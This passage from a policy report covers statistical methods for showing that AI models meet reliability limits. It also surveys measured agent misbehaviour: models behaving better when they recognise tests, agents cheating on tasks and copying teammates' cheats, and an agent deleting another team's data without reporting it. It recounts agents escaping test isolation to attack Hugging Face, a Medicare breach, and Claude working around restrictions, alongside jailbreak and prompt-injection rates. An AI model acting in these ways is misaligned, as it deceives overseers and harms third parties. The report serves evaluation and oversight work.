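|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |
| 4,000 | 29 | 4% | 98% |

An evaluator can save some of this work with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the evaluator wants to tell a 0.5 per cent failure rate from a 1 per cent rate, with a 5 per cent chance of error each way. A model that makes no mistakes passes after 585 tasks, and each mistake means it needs about 138 more tasks to pass. A model that makes five mistakes in the first 100 tasks fails. On average the test takes about 1,700 tasks for a model with the 0.5 per cent rate and 1,400 for one with the 1 per cent rate, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 3,100.

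Sequential tests have also needed fewer trials in practice. *Physical AI* describes one that compared ways of training robots with up to 32 per cent fewer. But a sequential test can still require more trials than testers can run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes a calculation in which a sequential test would need about 37,000 trials on average, and a fixed-size test about 62,000. In another setting in that paper, the testers had 320 trials, fewer than the theoretical minimum for every comparison they wanted to make.

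The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule before the test begins. A developer that watched the results of an ordinary test and stopped when they looked good could pass a model that doesn't meet the threshold. Repeating the test has the same effect. A model exactly at the 1 per cent limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-task test once, but a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A law would have to make developers register every attempt, including those they abandon.

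Some test results will not show whether a model meets the threshold, so *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85 per cent of the time, but after 50 trials the plausible range for its success rate starts at 78.9 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. Whether the agent can be sold then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer doesn't have to prove that the agent meets the threshold, it has little reason to pay for more testing.

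### Jobs with many steps

Errors compound over long jobs, so an agent with 99 per cent reliability per step completes only 37 per cent of 100-step jobs (0.99^100) if its errors are independent. To complete 99 per cent of such jobs, it could fail no more than about once in 10,000 steps. Confirming that rate takes about 30,000 steps without a failure. Since 299 complete jobs contain about the same number of steps, testing steps separately doesn't reduce the number a developer has to test.

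Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may get every later step wrong, while one that notices a mistake may go back and correct it. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 100 steps each and gets 1 per cent of all the steps wrong. It completes 99 of the jobs if the errors all fall in one job, but none if every job contains one error. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to test whole jobs. Pan and colleagues similarly warn engineers not to multiply together the reliabilities of a system's components without evidence that the components fail independently.

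Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities often split a job into parts, because an agent may almost never complete the whole thing. To find out whether an agent could set up its own computing infrastructure, for example, they divide the work into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and record whether it gets past. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what evaluators can conclude if the agent never gets past any of them.

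In one example, an agent must pass four milestones to finish a job, and it fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluator can be 97.5 per cent confident that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the job within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the agent can save its work in real use, which the test results don't show. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test.

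### Lessons from older software

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers began to control aircraft. The standard argument comes from Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers systems allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

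Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could test a program, fix each bug they found, and predict its eventual reliability from how fast it was improving. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first, and on less than 0.1 per cent after programmers fixed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

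Common bugs show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, report data on a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. AI developers who find bad answers and train the model to avoid them should expect a similar slowdown.

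Littlewood and Strigini also derive a simple rule for a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect a 50 per cent chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Someone who wants the same chance of a billion hours without failure needs to have seen a billion already, unless there are strong grounds for trusting the system before the test starts.

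A developer's good record with earlier models is only weak evidence that a new one meets the threshold. If its last nine models all met the standard, and an observer knows nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10-in-11 chance that the next one will. That is encouraging for a model that quotes air fares but far too low for one that could cause a catastrophe. The estimate also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, although developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

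Everyday AI failures are easier to measure than failures in flight control, because a developer can finish tests sooner by running thousands of copies of a model at once. If an airline's chatbot costs four cents per answer, three million test answers cost $120,000. If an agent's jobs cost $10 each, three million jobs cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford for an important product but not for every update.

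Checking the answers may cost more than producing them. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, three million answers take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. An automatic checker is much cheaper, but if it can't detect a certain kind of error, such as a plausible reference to a nonexistent court case, then a test that finds no errors provides no evidence about errors of that kind. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. They argue that computers had become fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so doubts about the test equipment and how answers were marked had become more important than the number of tests.

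They also object to being quoted as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which nobody can prove a system's reliability. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in every case.

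For frontier models, simply counting failures in tests seems practical for confirming failure rates down to perhaps one in a million on cheap, easily checked tasks, and one in a few thousand on long tasks that experts have to mark. It is useless for a yearly limit on catastrophes, because confirming that a model has less than a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one in a year would take about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe.

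### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Developers often report that a model never failed a certain test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model misgraded nothing in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, its true failure rate could still be about one in 900.

A developer can learn more from the same number of runs by making failures more common, measuring them, and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this with importance sampling, an old statistical method, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under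 the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 2,000 times more likely from that version than from the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000.

This method matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For the direct counts, the researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small models without using any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced something harmful, but 74 per cent did so at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times. An attacker can ask again as often as the developer allows, so a test that takes one answer per request can greatly underestimate the danger.

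ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed, relies on a comparison between two versions of a model, before and after safety training. Safety training changes the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. The method has three steps:

1. Reverse that change, and push further in the same direction, until failures are common.
2. Find a point at which failures are frequent but the failure rate is still rising steadily.
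3. Count the failures there, and use the word probabilities in the failed answers to calculate how fast the rate falls on the way back to the safe version.

In the main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the passwords. Two thousand runs usually produced no failures before or after the safety training, so a developer could not have told whether the training had helped. With about 1,000 labelled runs, Reichherzer and colleagues could estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates they found by direct counting. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another was five times too high.

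A regulator could allow for errors like these by requiring a margin. If the limit were one in 100,000, the developer might have to show an estimated rate below one in 300,000. That margin would cover most of the errors in this study, but an estimate eight times too low would still get an unsafe model approved. The evidence comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a model's failure rate without altering the model. A program generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weight given to each answer so that the copies don't inflate the estimate. The estimate is correct on average, however badly the program guesses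 which answers will fail, but bad guesses make it less precise.

Direct counting had put the failure rate on one story-writing prompt at about one in 80,000. On that prompt, the best version of the method was roughly twice as efficient as direct sampling, and a poorly chosen version was less efficient than direct sampling. Individual estimates still varied by more than the rate itself. The method's main advantage for a regulator is that it can handle a change in the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition and reused the old samples, their better versions gave estimates within about 2 per cent of the new rate, while two methods that had concentrated on the old definition gave estimates about 60 per cent too low.

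These three methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular request, but a developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tried yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by Anthropic researchers, describes a method for estimating this risk. It measures the chance of a harmful answer to each request in a small sample, then extends the trend among the ten riskiest to a larger number of requests. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse, which covered instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of how dangerous the single worst request would be were too low about a third of the time.

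These estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, which is acceptable for a warning but not for deciding that a model passes, so a regulator should use them to reject models rather than to approve them. An estimate above the limit is a good reason to withhold approval, or at least to test further. An estimate below it is weaker evidence, because the altered model may not produce every kind of failure that the original does. For this reason, when Reichherzer and colleagues reweighted the altered model's answers in one task, they got an estimate of about 1 per cent of the true rate.

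### When a clean record misleads

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Suppose a model fails 0.1 per cent of easy tasks and 5 per cent of hard ones. If a tenth of the test's tasks are hard, the model fails 0.59 per cent of them and passes a 1 per cent limit. If three-tenths of its customers' tasks are hard, it fails 1.57 per cent of them, which is over the limit. Test collections often don't match the real mixture of tasks, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out, though an evaluator who knows that mixture can correct for the difference. Small differences in wording matter too, since Angell and colleagues found that innocently rephrasing a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

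Similar tasks provide less evidence than different ones. A developer might write 30 questions and make 100 versions of each by changing the names and dates. If the model passes either all or none of the versions of each question, the 3,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as 30. Passing them all would then show that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

An update that trains a model to avoid one failure may introduce another, but repeating the full test after every update would be expensive. For small updates, an evaluator could give the old and new versions the same tasks and look only at those where one succeeds and the other fails, which usually takes fewer tasks than testing each version separately. Small changes could still add up to a large one, so a regulator would need to require the full test from time to time.

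Developers can also train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident. If 200 of the 299 tasks were in the model's training data, only the other 99 provide evidence, and a model that passes all 99 could still plausibly fail 3 per cent of the time. To avoid this, an evaluator can write new tasks and keep them secret until the test. Each set becomes less useful once the developer has seen the results, so writing new tasks is a continuing expense.

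The most troubling possibility is that a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because more testing then doesn't help. If a model never fails when a task looks like a test, but fails 2 per cent of the time otherwise, three million trials without a failure will make testers very confident that it is far more reliable than it is.

Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that recognition affects behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and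 the rate in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they broke rules less often when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by using real customers' tasks, and can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. They can also study its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods can prove that a model never recognises a test, so a rule that relied only on tests before release would be unwise for the most capable models.

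### Arguments, proofs and gradual release

A developer can offer other kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer might argue that a model will not help a novice make a pathogen because the model lacks the knowledge, because its safeguards block the request, or because the company would notice and suspend the user. The developer would then give evidence for each reason. Pan and colleagues recommend that the safety case also list the changes that would make the evidence out of date.

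Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would list the requirements for releasing a model while it is still in training, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and approval would come with conditions on how it could deploy the model. The paper acknowledges that designing reliable experiments is one of the main difficulties.

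An evaluator may also doubt whether the argument in a safety case is sound. Suppose the evaluator is 99 per cent sure that it is, and a sound case would mean a failure rate below one in a million. If the evaluator knows nothing about the failure rate when the case is unsound, the overall chance of failure could be as high as about one in 100. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that such uncertainty is inevitable and that expert judgement will therefore continue to matter.

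Adding safeguards helps less than it appears to. If three safeguards each let through one attack in 100 and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three. But if an attack that gets past one has an even chance of getting past each of the others, one in 400 gets through. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently.

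A mathematical proof would remove the need for sampling, but someone first has to express the requirement in mathematics. That is possible for "this program can't send data to any address outside the approved list", but hardly so for "this answer won't help a terrorist". Proofs are therefore most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as a gate that checks every action an agent tries to take. Even then, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. For example, a proof that an agent can't use the network doesn't rule out an employee copying its output to another machine.

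Gradual release gives the developer evidence from real use. It might start with a few thousand customers, watch for failures, and admit more people if the results are good. This avoids the problem of unrealistic test tasks and makes it harder for a model to behave well only in tests. However, a developer can expand access faster than its evidence justifies. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, if a model has handled 10,000 tasks without a failure and the next stage has 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in that stage is about 91 per cent for an observer who knows nothing else about the model. That risk is acceptable when the failure is a wrong fare that the company can refund, but not when the failure could help someone release a pathogen.

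Monitoring also has to detect failures and count tasks. Pan and colleagues stress that a list of incidents can't give a failure rate unless someone records how much people used the system. Ten complaints might come from 1,000 tasks or ten million, and customers who never notice an error won't complain. A developer could have experts check a random sample of real answers, with suitable privacy protections, and report the number of errors and the sample size.

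### Who would check

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in passing. It chooses the tasks, marks the answers and decides which attempts to report, and outsiders cannot easily see many of these decisions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's SB 53, describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that could do the checking.

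ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes starting with government testers because no private market for this work exists yet. Money is their main obstacle. At $10 a job, CAISI's entire annual budget of $15 million would pay for 1.5 million agent jobs, half the number needed to show that one model fails less than once in a million jobs.

Licensed private evaluators could employ more people and charge the developers, which creates the conflict of interest that Sexton worries about. Developers could also hire several evaluators and publish only the best result. If a developer with a model exactly at the limit did this with five separate tests, its chance of passing would rise from 5 per cent to 23 per cent. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, or by requiring every evaluator to send it their results directly.

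In autumn 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

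This kind of access would make several of the methods above much more useful. ALE needs the word probabilities from two versions of a model, and the methods of Angell, Liu and their colleagues need access to a model's internal activity. Customers generally can't get either through the product they buy. An evaluator inside the company could also find out whether test questions were in the training data, whether the developer had discarded bad results, and how the model behaved with real customers.

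Restrictions on an evaluator's report matter more if the report determines whether a model can be sold. An agreed scope might leave out the system with the worst problems, and a redaction might remove the figure that other researchers need to check a calculation. If the report were delayed until after launch, customers would be using the model before they could read it. A regulator could deal with much of this by receiving the full report before the model's release, even if the public version came later and left out trade secrets.

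## How reliable current models are in tests and in use

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents behave inconsistently, break rules and cheat. The results suggest that the best agents of 2026 could keep some kinds of failure within a limit of a few in 100, but they don't show that any agent could meet a limit of one in 1,000. Several of the year's most serious incidents happened while developers were testing models or using them in-house, which a rule about sales would not cover.

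### Doing the same job twice

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. If a law had relied on all 50, models could have failed for giving right answers.

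Every agent did each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had another model check the records for broken rules. From these results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What its metrics measure |
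|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
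| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do |

The first consistency metric for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, but so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. That is why the least accurate agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which got 16.7 per cent of tasks right, scored 0.80 on this metric, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. A reliability rule would therefore have to test accuracy as well as consistency.

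The metric for reworded requests is the agent's accuracy with the new wording divided by its accuracy with the original, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 68 per cent scores 0.85. Scores on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the agents handled broken tools better than reworded versions of ordinary customer requests.

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models on the tracker, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for the autumn 2026 models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

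The contrast between accuracy and reliability is real but smaller than it looks, because even a poor agent gets a high reliability score. The least accurate agent still scored 0.92 for robustness. Between the worst and best agents, the distance from a perfect score falls by about three-quarters for accuracy, from 83 points to 20, and by a little over half for reliability, from 31 to 13. A reliability score of 0.87 also doesn't show how often an agent fails, so a law could not simply require an overall reliability of 0.999.

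The predictability scores are more worrying for anyone who hopes to catch errors by having people check doubtful cases. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for telling its successes from its failures. This means that when it did one task correctly and another wrongly, it was more confident about the correct one 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. If a bank's staff checked the tenth of answers this agent was least confident about, they would catch few more errors than by checking a random tenth.

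Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. For example, an agent might score 0.85 on the other three groups, behave perfectly in 99 per cent of tasks and do the worst possible harm in the remaining 1 per cent. Its safety score would be 0.99, because the formula multiplies the share of tasks with violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Including that score would raise the agent's average from 0.85 to about 0.89. The researchers would treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet whatever its other scores are.

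The best agent broke a rule in about 1 per cent of tasks and the worst in 33 per cent, by the checking model's count. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The checking model can make mistakes, and when an agent's violation rate is near 1 per cent, a few mistakes could decide whether the agent passes. The study left out deliberate attacks, which would raise most agents' violation rates.

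One objection to these metrics, that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, is true of models that almost never fail. An agent that succeeds in 99.9 per cent of runs must score at least 0.996 for consistent outcomes, so a law that allowed at most one failure in 1,000 runs would hardly need a separate consistency test. At 80 per cent accuracy, the consistency metric is still useful because it separates agents that always fail the same tasks from those that might fail any of them.

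The team also had to fix two problems in its own work, and it published the changes. The original consistency formula wrongly gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Agents could also get the GAIA answers in several ways, including from a file that contained them and from copies online. If a law had tied sales to the original version, the formula error could have kept products off the market. Developers would therefore need a quick way to challenge a test, and a regulator would need the power to correct it.

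Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work. They want stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but nobody checks a refund issued by an unattended agent before the money is sent.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of whether agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

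Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows how five of the 20 models would do under three possible limits.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
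| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to show that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat far more than the others and would fail any limit a regulator is likely to choose, but too few to show whether a model with a rate near the limit meets it. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1 per cent rate as Fable 5.2, and Faisal reports a plausible range for Opus 5.5 of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Opus 5.5 would therefore fail a 5 per cent limit if the developer had to prove that the model met it, but would stay on sale if the regulator had to prove that it didn't.

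Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats add much less evidence than new scenarios would. An agent that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8 per cent, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Another agent might always cheat in one kind of situation, which makes up 5 per cent of customers' work, and never otherwise. If an evaluator picked 25 scenarios at random from that work, there would be a 28 per cent chance that none was of that kind, and the agent would score zero.

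Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to test whether an agent would take a shortcut, rather than picking them at random from customers' work. Many real jobs offer no shortcut worth taking, so the rates are good for comparing models but don't predict how often a customer's agent will cheat. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private and pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers.

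The ranking changes with the kind of failure. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On requests for help with biological weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 77 per cent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once. A limit on the success rate of single attempts would need to be very low, or come with a duty to cut off users who keep trying.

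### Rates that depend on the test

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating cheated. The tests were hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text without breaking certain rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model did 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1. If the runs were independent, the plausible range for GPT-5.4 would be about 11 to 17 per cent, clearly above a 10 per cent limit. For Opus 4.7 it would be about 6.5 to 11.7 per cent, so even 475 runs would not show whether the model met that limit.

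METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before, according to the news site Forkast. The US administration still approved the model's broad launch. Official approval limits a kind of failure only if models can be denied approval because of it.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model is found to cheat. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed the forbidden shortcuts and warned that cheating meant failure. Under a 10 per cent limit, the models as a group would therefore have failed with the first instructions and passed with the strictest, although four models cheated more under the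 strict wording. A regulator would have to test models with the instructions that customers actually give, which are seldom so careful.

Cheating also inflates scores on reliability tests. In Dreadnode's study, models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks under the first instructions but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. An evaluator who counted passes would have overestimated their honest success rate by more than half. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a dependable check. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

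Testing agents one at a time can miss behaviour that appears when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate was 94 per cent when the cheat was labelled as accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

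Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a fresh problem, with no teammates' work to look at. Among agents that had seen no earlier work, 32 per cent cheated. A developer could therefore pass a test of single agents and then sell the model to a customer who runs hundreds of copies together. If customers use a model in teams, the operating conditions in its approval need to include teams.

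### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Models have improved since, but these figures show how quickly the task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

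On a curve of this kind, the odds of success on a task of length t are

(h/t)^b,

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give a b of about 0.58. Requiring 90 per cent success would then limit the model to tasks of about seven minutes, and requiring 99 per cent would limit it to tasks of about seven seconds. The last figure goes far beyond what METR's data can support, since a few badly written tasks could account for most failures at that level. But a rule that demanded 99 per cent success would clearly permit much shorter jobs than the headline horizon suggests.

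A rule could use this relationship by approving a model for jobs up to a certain length. Customers could still use the model for longer jobs, but the company could not advertise it for that purpose. The evaluator would have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated, because counting them as successes would raise the length limit for the models that cheat most.

### Failures in products on sale

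A condition on sale is most likely to prevent failures in finished products. Rabanser and colleagues describe several such failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without asking the user to confirm. New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers argue that their metrics could have revealed each weakness before release.

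Testing would most plausibly have caught Operator's failure. Operator was meant to ask before making a purchase, so an evaluator could have run a few hundred shopping tasks and counted the purchases made without confirmation. Testing could plausibly have caught the chatbot's failure too, since a lawyer could have written the questions. The database deletion would have been harder to catch. If the assistant did this once in 100,000 jobs, a test of 3,000 jobs would have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. The researchers also chose their metrics after learning of the failures, whereas a regulator would have to choose them beforehand.

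Replit and New York City built their products on other companies' models. A rule that tested only the underlying model would not have covered the instructions, permissions and databases they added. No matter how reliable the model was, Replit could have limited the damage by denying the assistant permission to delete live data.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot shows how a product can pass short tests and fail in longer use. In 2023, during long conversations, it invented facts, became hostile and urged a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. An approval rule could have required that limit from the start, but only if evaluators had tested conversations lasting hours.

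Liability can deal with some of the failures that testing misses. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong rule about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The customer had a written record, a clear loss and a company to claim against, but many victims of AI errors lack at least one of these.

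### Failures before sale, or apart from it

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

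A condition on sale would not have prevented this, because the agents were working for OpenAI in a test. An approval rule would also require this kind of test. Even if the model had already been on sale, failing approval would have stopped customers from using it, but OpenAI could still have tested it.

The agents in this incident looked for ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached the answer. Some put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. METR concluded that together the agents achieved things none could have done alone. An evaluator who tested each agent separately could have missed the danger, and one who relied on records the agents could change might have missed it even when testing them as a group.

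*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports further cases, which OpenAI and the UK's safety institute disclosed on the same day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents using both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during the British evaluation. A government body ran that evaluation, so moving testing from companies to the state does not by itself make it safe.

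An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A condition on sale would have helped only if a customer was using the agent and the approval tests checked whether the model entered systems without permission. It would not have applied if OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes. Either way, it would not have shortened the three-month delay, which calls for a duty to report incidents quickly.

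In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The actions happened during tests and in-house work, so a rule about sales would not have covered them.

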